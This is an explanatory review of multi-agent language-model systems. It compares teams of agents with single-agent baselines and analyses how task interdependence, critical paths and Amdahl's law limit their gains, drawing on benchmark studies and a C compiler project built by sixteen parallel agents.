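# Task interdependence and failure modes of multi-agent language-model systems

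## Teams of language-model agents and how they are compared with a single agent

In a multi-agent language-model system, two or more AI agents, each run by a large language model, work on the same task. Several AI companies offer such systems for coding, and researchers have tried them on web research, financial analysis, planning and mathematics. The hope is that agents, like people in a team, can divide a job, check each other's work and finish sooner. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence so far as mixed and highly dependent on the task. Studies disagree partly because researchers compared teams with different baselines.

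### Agents, copies and teams

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it reads its context, reasons, uses a tool such as a search engine or a code runner, and sees the result. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formalize this loop in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. At step t, the agent has a history h(t), which starts as the task description. It chooses an action a(t) based on h(t), and the environment returns an observation o(t). The next history, h(t+1), is h(t) with a(t) and o(t) appended. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so when the history outgrows the window, some of it must be removed.

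A coding task from Mieczkowski and colleagues will serve as an example throughout. Agents had to write a library of mathematical functions in twenty parts, each with a description, a required output and a file of tests. A single agent would read the first description, write the function, run the tests, fix any failures and move on. By the twentieth part, its context would contain a record of the previous nineteen, including small choices that nobody specified, such as whether a function returns an error or an empty value when its input makes no sense.

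Two or more agents working on one task make a team, such as five agents writing the library together. If the agents are copies, they run on the same weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model) and differ only in their context. The copies writing the square-root function and the averages function are equally capable, but neither has the other's decisions in its context until it reads the other's file or receives a message. Often one agent is an orchestrator, which divides the work, assigns it to the others and combines the results. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a documentation page for the AI company's coding tool, describes a team in which a lead session assigns and combines the work and every teammate has its own context window.

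The line between a single agent and a team is partly a matter of convention. Kim and colleagues count an agent that rereads and criticises its own work as one agent, because all the reasoning runs through one loop. *The More the Better?* (2026), a comparison on a financial review task, counts any model call with its own instructions and context as an agent, so splitting a long prompt into three calls makes a team. The difference matters for reading the literature, because "agents" that vote on an exam question have little in common with agents that edit the same twenty files for an hour. Kim and colleagues point out that most tests of teams have used questions a model can answer in one response, without using tools or changing its environment.

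### Five arrangements

Most experiments use some version of the five arrangements that Kim and colleagues compared in their study of 260 configurations. In the table, k is the maximum number of steps an agent may take, n the number of agents, r the number of orchestrator rounds, d the number of discussion rounds and p the number of rounds of messages between workers. The call counts are orders of growth, not exact totals.

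| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | On the maths library | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Nobody | One agent writes all twenty functions in turn | k |
| Independent | Each agent reports to a final combining step | Five agents work without contact; a last step joins their output | nk + 1 |
| Centralized | The orchestrator with each worker | An orchestrator hands out functions, reads what comes back and hands out more | rnk + r |
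| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | Five agents discuss the library in rounds until they settle on a version | dnk + 1 |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator with each worker, and some workers with each other | As in the centralized case, but the author of one function can ask the author of another | rnk + r + p |

With five agents, ten steps each and three rounds, the formulas give 10 calls for the single agent, 51 for the independent arrangement and more than 150 for each of the other three. A team's calls can be limited. Kim and colleagues held the total number of iterations equal by giving each team member fewer steps and the single agent more. The table shows why a team makes more calls than a single agent when there is no such limit.

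The products fit the scheme fairly well. Claude Code's ordinary "subagents" mostly report back to the session that started them, so they are centralized. Its "agent teams" are hybrids because they have a lead, but their members also message each other directly.

In Kim and colleagues' "independent" system, the final step joins the agents' outputs without voting on or checking them. This is quite different from having five agents each attempt the whole library and keeping the best attempt. A poor score for the first method is not evidence against the second, which is one of the hardest baselines for a team to beat.

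### Quality, time and cost

"More agents help" can mean that they produce a better result, finish sooner or cost less. Suppose one agent writes the maths library in 60 minutes with a million tokens, and five agents write it in 20 minutes with 1.8 million. The speedup, which is the time one agent needs divided by the time the team needs, is 3, but the cost is 80% higher. The quality could be better or worse. Five agents may catch an error that one would miss, but they may also write functions that pass their own tests yet handle bad input in five different ways. The team would suit someone with a deadline but not someone with a tight budget.

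Even these measures come in several versions. Time can mean elapsed time or the total working time of all the agents, and in the example the five agents might have worked a total of 100 minutes. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for auditing such comparisons, requests that researchers log six resources: tokens spent on reasoning, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools or checkers. The method compares each resource separately and never adds them up, because there is no natural way to convert minutes into compiler calls.

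In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) built a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on one model and used an automatic search to improve the three sets of instructions. They gave a single executor the same kind of search with the same number of model calls. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded in 76.9% of cases and the single agent in 75.4%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.80), but the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0. The three roles act one after another, so the extra calls don't obviously save time. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might make more use of a planner.

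### Why the baseline decides the verdict

Suppose five agents pass 90% of the tests on the maths library and one agent passes 80%, but the five use four times as many tokens. The messages between the agents may have helped. Or any use of four times the tokens might have helped, including letting one agent review its work, or running it four times and keeping the version that passes the most tests. Comparing the team with one ordinary run of a single agent does not show which explanation is right.

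Later papers cite Anthropic's June 2025 account of its multi-agent research system as an early case. Kim and colleagues cite it for the figure that agents consume 15 times more tokens, but they do not say what the baseline is. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, cite it for the argument that much of the apparent advantage of teams comes from using more computation to run the models. The argument carries some weight because Anthropic had built such a system and had good reason to credit the design.

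Anthropic later reported a narrow advantage for a multi-agent set-up in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the team scored 86.57% and the best single agent 83.73%. Anthropic had corrected both scores after some runs turned out to contain unintended solutions. It marked three of the single agent's answers wrong without a second try but let the team redo eleven problems, and the team answered eight of them correctly. If Anthropic had marked all eleven wrong, the gap would be closer to 2.2 points than to 2.8. The two scores alone also don't show whether a single agent would have closed the gap if it had used as many tokens as the team.

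What a fair test needs is easiest to see as a sum. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits a team's lead over a single run into two parts:

team − single run = (team − best method without communication at the same budget) + (that method − single run)

The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of using more computation. Nobody can measure the best possible method, so researchers use a strong baseline instead. In 2025, Choi and colleagues published results on debate, in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Over 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single run averaged 67.0%, five debating agents averaged 71.5%, and a majority vote over five independent answers, without debate, averaged 74.7%. The 4.5-point gain from a single run to five debating agents therefore combines a 7.7-point gain from the extra answers with a 3.2-point loss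 from the debate.

The same thing has happened in other studies, although it is hard to tell how typical it is. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single "greedy" pass, where the model runs once and always picks its most likely next token. All 123 also had a baseline of several samples, and against that stronger baseline 53 of the gains vanished. Most of those 53 gains over the greedy pass had been small enough to be noise. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so the proportion is not a reliable estimate for the whole field.

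The audit uses a rule that is useful for every experiment in this field. A baseline rules out a benefit from coordination if it uses no more resources than the team and performs at least as well. An experiment establishes a benefit only if the team outperforms a baseline that uses at least as many resources, so beating one that uses fewer is inconclusive.

Equal numbers of agents do not make equal budgets, because agents also spend tokens on reading each other. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate costs as many tokens as

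KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. Five agents over three rounds make fifteen calls. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a debate on exam-style questions, with a small open model, it used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers. It scored 56.7%. A vote over 16 answers, at lower cost, scored 58.1%, which is no real difference, but the debate had bought nothing with its extra tokens.

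Voting works only when agents can give the same answer. Five agents that each write twenty functions will never produce identical code, so for work like the maths library the natural baseline is best-of-N, which means running N agents separately, scoring every attempt and keeping the best. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the expected score of one run is their mean, 5.4. The expected best of two, averaged over all ten pairs, is 7.1, and the best of all five is 9. The score rises even though no agent has improved or communicated with another. Best-of-N needs a way to score the attempts, which the test files provide for the maths library. A research report may have no equivalent test, in which case a model has to read all the attempts and choose one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi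 counts that as the smallest possible form of communication, which makes the distinction between a baseline and a team less clear.

The other baseline is a single agent with the team's entire budget. Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and several kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require several steps of fact-finding, and tested three model families. At every budget except the smallest, which allowed hardly any reasoning, the single agent performed best or was statistically tied with the best. The budgets covered only reasoning tokens, not prompts or final answers.

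A fair test needs both baselines, a single agent with a larger budget and the best of several separate attempts, because either can be weak on its own. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a machine-learning problem scored out of 100, a single agent averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, so beating the twelve-hour agent would have been weak evidence for teamwork. The expected best of ten separate attempts was much higher, at 69.1, but a team of ten agents that shared a forum averaged 79.0. On eight of the twelve tasks, the average team score beat the expected best of ten separate attempts. The budgets were matched in agent-hours, not tokens, so the comparison is imperfect, but I see no way to attribute these gains to extra attempts, because the baseline also had ten. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) compared a jointly trained team with both baselines and found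 similar average scores for all three, with the team finishing soonest.

Copies of a capable model can work at the same time and read each other's files in seconds. Yet a team of them often achieves little more than a single agent with the same budget, and sometimes less, though on certain tasks it achieves clearly more. One possible explanation is that the agents do not share the same plan, division of work, conventions and picture of the current state, so their parts do not fit together. The other is that task interdependence, the degree to which one part of a task needs the results or decisions of another, limits the team however well its agents agree.

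## How strongly the parts of a task depend on one another

An agent can write a maths library's square-root function without knowing anything about its average function, so two agents can write them at the same time. But the standard-deviation function normally calls the variance function, which calls the average function, so an agent can't test the standard-deviation function properly until the other two work.

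### Dependency graphs and the critical path

A dependency graph shows each part of a task as a point, with an arrow from one part to another if the later part needs a result or a decision from the earlier one. A task with few arrows is decomposable, which means agents can do its parts separately and combine them with little further work. If the arrows form a single chain, agents must do the parts one at a time, so extra agents sit idle.

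The longest chain, measured in time, is the critical path. Engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand worked out the method in the late 1950s to schedule work on chemical plants. Give each part i a duration t(i). The earliest it can finish is

F(i) = t(i) + the largest F(j) among the parts j that i needs,

or just t(i) if it needs nothing. The largest F in the graph is the length of the critical path, C. If W is the total working time, then n equally fast agents need at least as long as the larger of C and W/n.

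Suppose each of the twenty functions takes three minutes, so the total work W is 60 minutes. Six of them form a chain (sum, average, variance, standard deviation, correlation, regression line) and the other fourteen don't depend on any others, so the longest chain C is 18 minutes. Three agents need at least 20 minutes and four need at least 18. A fifth agent saves no time because the chain still takes 18 minutes. The true time will be longer, since the calculation leaves out messages, merging and mistakes. One of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's two measures of elapsed time follows the same idea but adds the time agents spend waiting for each other between rounds.

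The critical path limits only how fast a team can finish. A long critical path can explain why five agents take as much time as a single agent, but if their work is also worse, something else must be the cause.

### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence between the parts of an organisation. These categories also apply fairly well to agents.

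In pooled interdependence, the parts exchange nothing, but the whole needs all of them. Summarising a thousand contracts is an example. *APWA* (Rose, Laws and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such work. A manager agent writes one subtask template with placeholders, which software fills in from a table of data, so the template is no longer for a thousand contracts than for ten. Workers then carry out the subtasks without communicating, and each sees only the inputs that the manager passed to it.

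In sequential interdependence, the output of one part is the input of the next. For example, to craft an object in the video game Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, lays out the materials and then crafts the object, and it needs the result of each step for the next.

In reciprocal interdependence, each part of a task depends on what the other produces. Thompson's example was an airline, where maintenance crews supply aircraft that are fit to fly and flight crews return aircraft that need maintenance. A comparable task for an agent is telephone support. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) uses a benchmark in which a simulated customer changes settings on a phone while the agent works on the company's side. The customer acts on the agent's instruction, and the agent bases its next instruction on how the phone responded.

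Thompson matched each kind of interdependence with a way of coordinating. Standard rules are enough for pooled work, sequential work needs a schedule, and reciprocal work needs mutual adjustment, in which people keep exchanging new information. The critical-path formula can't handle reciprocal work directly, because a reciprocal dependency puts a loop in the graph and makes F(i) depend on itself. A planner can unroll the loop into rounds (a draft, a reply, a revised draft), but rarely knows in advance how many rounds there will be.

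Agents behave more predictably when the task fixes the order of work. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) ran a chained coding task and a distributed one, which left the team free to organise itself, in two sessions with the same model. The exponent of the fitted scaling curve for the chained task was the same to two decimal places in both sessions. For the distributed task it was 1.76 in one session and 2.44 in the other, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. A single run of a team on an open-ended task is therefore weak evidence about that team.

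Interdependence is separate from difficulty. Twenty unsolved problems from unrelated fields would be extremely hard, but none would depend on another. A three-step recipe is easy, even though its steps must be done in order. Interdependence and difficulty are easy to confuse because a long chain of steps also gives a single agent more chances to fail.

It also matters when the dependencies are discovered. A planner can draw most of the dependency graph for the maths library from the twenty descriptions. Nobody can do this in advance for Yang and Shi's conversations, because the customer supplies information turn by turn and may change the goal. Rose and colleagues' system partly handles this by working in rounds, with the manager inspecting the workers' findings before planning again. Late discoveries are worse for a team than for a single agent. If one agent on the maths library notices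 halfway through that most functions need a common treatment of missing values, the other four have probably each chosen a treatment already.

### A controlled comparison on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested how much the structure of a task matters by running the same five arrangements on very different kinds of work. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, of which Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored lowest and GPT-5 highest on their index of general capability. They first reported 180 configurations on four benchmarks. The revised version adds two more benchmarks, bringing the total to 260 configurations. They ran the added benchmarks on only eight models because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the meantime. Prompts and tools stayed the same across arrangements, and most teams had three agents, plus an orchestrator if the arrangement required one.

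The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's average success rate, so +80.8% on Finance-Agent means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The complexity score runs from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Work | Complexity score | Single agent | Best team arrangement | Worst team arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Analysts' questions about companies | 0.41 | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
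| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 0.42 | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 0.00 | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across many web pages | 0.84 | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 0.26 | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 0.41 | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

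The average change across all benchmarks and team arrangements was −0.3%, but individual results ranged from a 70% loss to an 81% gain, so the average is little help in choosing a design.

Kim and colleagues looked at records of individual runs to explain the contrast between Finance-Agent and PlanCraft. One PlanCraft task was to craft a diorite wall. The single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move six blocks of diorite into a two-by-three pattern and craft the wall. A centralized team divided the same task among three agents. One researched the recipe, although a lookup is instantaneous. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third did the crafting. The dependency graph is a chain of three short steps, so dividing the task added messages without letting any two steps happen at once.

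In a Finance-Agent run, the single agent searched the web for news of a merger, then searched company filings, and spent turns three to seven on further sources, one at a time, without covering enough of them. In the centralized team, three agents could each start without the others' findings. One covered the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

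Kim and colleagues chose the two traces as examples, but the rest of the Finance-Agent results fit them. Even the independent arrangement, in which agents did not communicate, gained about 57%, roughly seven tenths of the best team's gain. We would expect this if the interdependence was mostly pooled.

The complexity score, by contrast, explains very little. It is nearly the same for Finance-Agent and PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams should start to lose above a score of about 0.40, which would put Finance-Agent, the teams' largest success, just on the losing side. They conclude that decomposability matters more than complexity. That is plausible, but they inferred decomposability from the traces after seeing the results instead of measuring it separately. The complexity score could not have been an independent explanation anyway, because one of its three components is the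 loss that teams suffered on the benchmark. A cleaner test would be to draw the dependency graphs before running any agents.

### What the fixed budget does to the result

Three agents can't outperform one on the diorite wall because the work is a chain of three steps. That doesn't explain why they should do 39% to 70% worse, since one of the three could in principle do the whole job while the others did nothing.

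Part of the teams' loss in performance on PlanCraft probably came from dividing a small token budget over more turns. Kim and colleagues report that they matched single agents and teams on reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average and centralized teams took 27.7, which leaves about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent and 170 for a team. They also report that keeping track of the game state used up most of the tokens before the agents could communicate, and that the messages then left fewer tokens for reasoning. A larger budget might have removed this part of the loss.

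It is hard to tell how closely the budgets matched. The published settings allow a single agent ten steps and a centralized team up to 45, with three workers taking three steps each in up to five rounds. Yang and Shi looked for a description of a token limit that the software enforced during each run and found none. If the teams had more resources, the PlanCraft result is stronger, because the teams lost despite the advantage, but the Finance-Agent result is weaker, because a single agent with 28 turns might have read the same sources. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report a general form of this objection from Ao and colleagues. They argue that a difference in scores can't be attributed to coordination if the two arrangements also differ in how much information reaches the final decision, as they do when three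 agents search three sources and a single agent runs out of turns.

Yang and Shi's own experiment separates the effect of token budget from that of team structure a little better. Their team consisted of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the company's database and an adviser on company policy. The team could use up to four times as many tokens as a single agent typically used. It did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 pairings of a model with a type of customer service, and tied in the other. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit on the three pairings where the single agent was weakest, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times its median number of tokens.

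Part of that loss came from the design. The orchestrator wrote orders for the database agent without seeing that agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orders exactly as written, below the 90% minimum Yang and Shi had set beforehand. When they later showed the orchestrator the tool definitions in a small trial, the share rose to 72%, but they did not repeat the main experiment. Their results are good evidence against this team but weaker evidence against customer-service teams in general.

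### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also offer an explanation based more on the agents' ability than on the task's structure. If a single agent already succeeds on most tasks, a team has little left to gain and still has the overhead of coordination. They estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent's success rate reaches about 45%.

The figure comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the success rates of all 260 configurations. Two of its coefficients matter here. The one for the number of agents is 0.040, and the one for the number of agents multiplied by the single agent's success rate is −0.236. If z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average, then the effect of adding agents is proportional to

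0.040 − 0.236z,

which is zero when z = 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this to roughly 45%. The conversion is puzzling, because a positive z lies above the average, and the average single-agent success rate in the study was 46.6%.

The uncertainty about the coefficients matters more than the conversion. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with the other coefficient held fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The p-value for the −0.236 rose from 0.004 to 0.105 when Kim and colleagues accounted for the fact that 45 configurations on the same benchmark are not independent pieces of evidence. The term that remained statistically significant after this correction is the single agent's success rate by itself. Its positive coefficient means that configurations succeed more often where single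 agents do, which is unsurprising and does not establish a ceiling on teamwork.

Kim and colleagues then tested the threshold on 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. In 15 of them, it correctly predicted whether the best of the four team arrangements would outperform the single agent. But each score is based on only twenty tasks, and in five of the 15 correct predictions the team and the single agent differed by one task. Chance can also produce this pattern. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, both alone and in a team, and the team scores 50%. The team appears to help below the threshold if the model happens to score 40% alone, and to do harm above it if the model happens to score 60%.

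Yang and Shi prove a general version of this. Let β be the true slope of a team's gain against the single agent's ability, and λ the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences in ability. The slope that researchers observe when they compare the gain with the single agent's own score tends towards

λβ − (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.8 and no true relation between gain and ability (β = 0), the observed slope would be −0.2. Yang and Shi simulated a check that used 16 pairings. The check got 15 predictions right in 4% of simulated studies when the gain fell with ability, and in 1% when it did not. Getting 15 of 16 right is therefore some evidence for a real relation, but weaker evidence than the 94% accuracy suggests.

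In their own data, Yang and Shi had two pairings clearly below 45%, where the threshold predicts that a team should help, but the teams lost by 13 and 22 points. To avoid comparing a gain with its own baseline, they measured each model's ability on different types of customer service, and then could not tell whether the gain falls with ability. In the journal version of their study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle, which seems about right.

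Comparing Finance-Agent with PlanCraft can't show whether the 45% threshold or task structure better explains the gains from using teams, because the two benchmarks differ in both respects. BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench are more informative. Single agents succeeded about as often on them as on Finance-Agent, at rates between 31% and 35%, but the best teams gained only 9.2% and 1.7%, respectively. A low single-agent success rate leaves room for improvement but isn't enough to produce it. The most plausible explanation for the larger gain on Finance-Agent is that its sources are separable.

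### How well the study predicts

Kim and colleagues report that their equation picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, which they did not use to fit it. Choosing at random would be right 20% of the time, and choosing by the model's capability alone 54%. But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the equation had already been fitted to other models' results on the same tasks. The 87% therefore does not measure how well the equation would work for a company with a new kind of task.

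The equation did worse in a small test on newer models, in which Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that hybrid teams would score highest with all three models, at 56%, but they scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team did best with each model.

The equation's overall fit is modest. On configurations left out of the fitting, its R² was 0.373, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 no better than always guessing the average. A much simpler equation, using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360. Adding the measures of coordination and their interactions, sixteen parameters in all, raised R² by 0.013. Kim and colleagues' results show clearly that the value of a team varies with the task, but their equation explains little of why it varies.

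The companies have since replaced all nine models, and it is unclear in which direction this changes the conclusions. Crafting a diorite wall takes the same chain of steps for any model, but if the threshold is real, better models will pass 45% on more tasks and need teams less often. On BrowseComp-Plus, the newer models still gained from the best team, by 6.7% for GPT-5.2, 38.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 41.2% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. None of the three exceeded 45% alone, so these gains also fit the threshold, but the older models had gained at most 9.2% on the same benchmark.

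### The C compiler project

Every benchmark in Kim and colleagues' study came with its tools and tests already in place, but in a real project people can change them. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, describes a case where such a change let sixteen agents share a task they could not share before. Carlini set sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, dates Carlini's account to February 5, 2026.

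The team had no orchestrator, and its agents did not message each other. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it added a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the later one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents', removed the file and started again in a new session. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

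At first the work was easy to divide because the C compiler test suite contained hundreds of separate programs, and each agent picked a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source project, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile. Both stages were close to pooled interdependence.

Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, and progress stopped. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini writes that running sixteen agents "didn't help because each was stuck solving the same task."

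Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler that already handled the kernel correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled the selected files correctly. If the kernel failed, at least one of those files exposed a bug, and the test program could narrow the search by recompiling some of them with GCC. If one file in a selection of 100 causes the failure, halving the selection each time finds it in about seven builds. Because each agent had a different selection, sixteen agents could now find and fix sixteen different bugs.

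The bugs had always been in different files, and most were unrelated. The test made them depend on one another, because it gave one result for the whole kernel and the earliest bug hid the rest. If Carlini had drawn a dependency graph before the change, it would have shown the kernel as a single part. A graph drawn afterwards would have shown many parts with few dependencies between them, although the kernel and the goal were the same.

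Some parts of the task still depended on one another. A few pairs of files worked when the agents' compiler compiled either one alone but failed when it compiled both, and the agents needed another technique to find those pairs. Near the end of the project, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked before, even after Carlini added stricter automatic checks.

In nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, the sixteen agents wrote 100,000 lines of code that can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors. Carlini did not run a single agent with the same budget, so the project doesn't show that sixteen agents were better value than one. It does show that a change in the tests allowed the same team to work in parallel, when previously the extra agents had added nothing. Carlini himself changed the tests, which fits Willison's summary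 of a review by the compiler engineer Chris Lattner that design becomes more important as AI automates the writing of code.

### Whether a task has an inherent structure

The compiler project makes it difficult to treat interdependence as a property of a task alone, because it also depends on the tests, the tools and how somebody has divided the task. A task's inherent structure would be whatever remains under the best possible division, and an experiment that tries one division can't measure that. A team may fail only because the task was divided poorly, as it was when three agents shared the diorite wall. To argue that no division would work, one needs a reason why each step needs the result of the one before. There is such a reason for the wall, and there appeared to be one for the kernel until Carlini found a way around it.

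How much the parts depend on one another also varies with the size of the task. Agents can't usefully share the work of crafting one wall, but a hundred agents in separate games could each craft one.

Communication can create dependencies that the task does not have. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents publish findings to a shared store and nobody assigns them subtasks. With a small open model, performance kept improving up to 128 agents, while rival systems showed diminishing or negative returns, as in Kim and colleagues' work. The paper attributes the rivals' weaker scaling to each agent reading everything the others write. If so, some of the losses that researchers have attributed to the tasks themselves came from how agents shared information.

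Removing a dependency usually has a drawback. On the maths library, the agent writing the standard deviation could compute the average itself instead of waiting for the average function, but the library would then contain the same calculation twice, and an agent might later correct only one copy. Carlini found that code written by language models often duplicates existing functions, and assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. The agents could instead agree at the start on the name and exact behaviour of the average function, so that others can write code that uses it before it exists. A team that is good at reaching agreement can therefore make a task less interdependent, which means the two explanations for disappointing teams are not fully separate.

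Carlini's method used GCC, an existing and correct C compiler, for comparison. Most projects have no existing correct version of the program they are building, so they need another way to test its parts separately.

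## Amdahl's law and the work that cannot be divided

In most projects, some steps have to wait for others, however the work is divided. Amdahl's law gives the most time that extra workers can save when a fixed share of the work must be done in sequence. Computer scientists use it for processors, but the derivation doesn't depend on the kind of worker.

### Deriving the law

Suppose a task takes a single agent one unit of time. A team can spread a share p of the work evenly over its members, but only one agent at a time can do the remaining 1 − p, the serial share. With N agents, the serial work takes as long as before and the rest takes p/N, so the total time is

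T(N) = (1 − p) + p/N.

Since T(1) = 1, the speedup is

S(N) = T(1)/T(N) = 1/((1 − p) + p/N).

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p), which no team can exceed.

| Parallel share p | Two agents | Five agents | Twenty agents | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 6.90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

If half the work is serial, five agents already achieve 1.67 of a possible 2, and fifteen more add only 0.23.

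Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, made the argument without an equation. About 40% of the instructions that computers then executed were data-management housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential. Amdahl thought that designers might halve this share but probably could not cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that parallel processors could raise a computer's throughput by a factor of five to seven at most.

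### Twenty coding subtasks with three structures

The maths library in the earlier examples comes from a test of this law on agents. Mieczkowski and colleagues used three coding projects (the library, a sales-data pipeline and a program for drawing vector graphics), each with twenty functions to write. They prepared three versions of each project. In the highly parallel version, two functions formed a chain and the other eighteen were independent (p = 0.9). The chain had ten functions in the mixed version (p = 0.5) and sixteen in the highly serial one (p = 0.2).

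Mieczkowski and colleagues tested teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, repeating each condition five times and measuring elapsed time. Software assigned every function before the run and gave the whole chain to one agent, so the agents did not need to negotiate.

As predicted, speedups were larger on the more parallel projects. On the highly parallel projects they averaged 2.19, significantly below the average Amdahl bound of 2.74 for teams of two to five. On the highly serial projects the average was 1.13, and the teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent. Agents with nothing to do kept writing messages. In one run on a mixed project, 45% of the replies contributed nothing, and some only congratulated the agent that was working through the chain.

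GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall on the highly parallel projects. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, the difference from the bound was not significant (p = 0.45). That doesn't show that the Claude teams reached the bound, because run times vary a good deal and a test on noisy data can easily miss a real shortfall. Showing that they reached it would require a confidence interval that excludes any shortfall large enough to matter.

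Amdahl's bound is also too strict for small teams in this experiment. It is derived for cases where everyone else is idle during the serial work, as when four agents wait for a fifth to write the plan. Here, the other agents could write independent functions while one agent worked through the chain. By the critical-path calculation, if every function takes equally long, five agents can finish the highly parallel version in the time of four functions, a speedup of 5 where Amdahl's formula gives 3.57. The maximum speedup is 2 instead of 1.67 for the mixed version, and 1.25 instead of 1.19 for the highly serial one. The two methods give the same ceilings for very large teams.

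The highly parallel teams therefore fell further short than the published comparison suggests, since two to five agents could have averaged a speedup of about 3.5. Even a team that exactly matched the speedup Amdahl's law predicts would have lost some time.

Part of the loss came from waiting, because the agents worked in rounds and each round lasted until the slowest agent had replied. The slowest typically took 2.64 seconds longer than the average, and the delay was larger on the mixed projects (3.91 seconds) than on the highly parallel ones (1.73). Amdahl's law leaves out this delay because it assumes the work is divided evenly. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains an orchestrator for web research, likewise notes that if four subagents need five steps each and a fifth needs thirty, the round takes thirty steps, and launching a sixth doesn't help. In a second experiment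 by Mieczkowski and colleagues, where agents chose their own functions, the speedups were lower still.

### Quality, and where p comes from

Like the critical path, Amdahl's law limits only how fast a team can finish, so it can't explain the teams' lower scores on PlanCraft or their higher scores on Finance-Agent. A measured speedup can also hide a loss of quality. Mieczkowski and colleagues counted a function as finished when the agent reported it finished, without checking that it passed its tests. In *Claim Plane* (2026), a study of coding agents working on pairs of changes to the same software, running the two agents at once took 134 seconds on average and running them one after the other took 181, a speedup of 1.35. But the parallel arrangement was also the least reliable when the two changes conflicted, and repairing the result may take up the 47 seconds saved.

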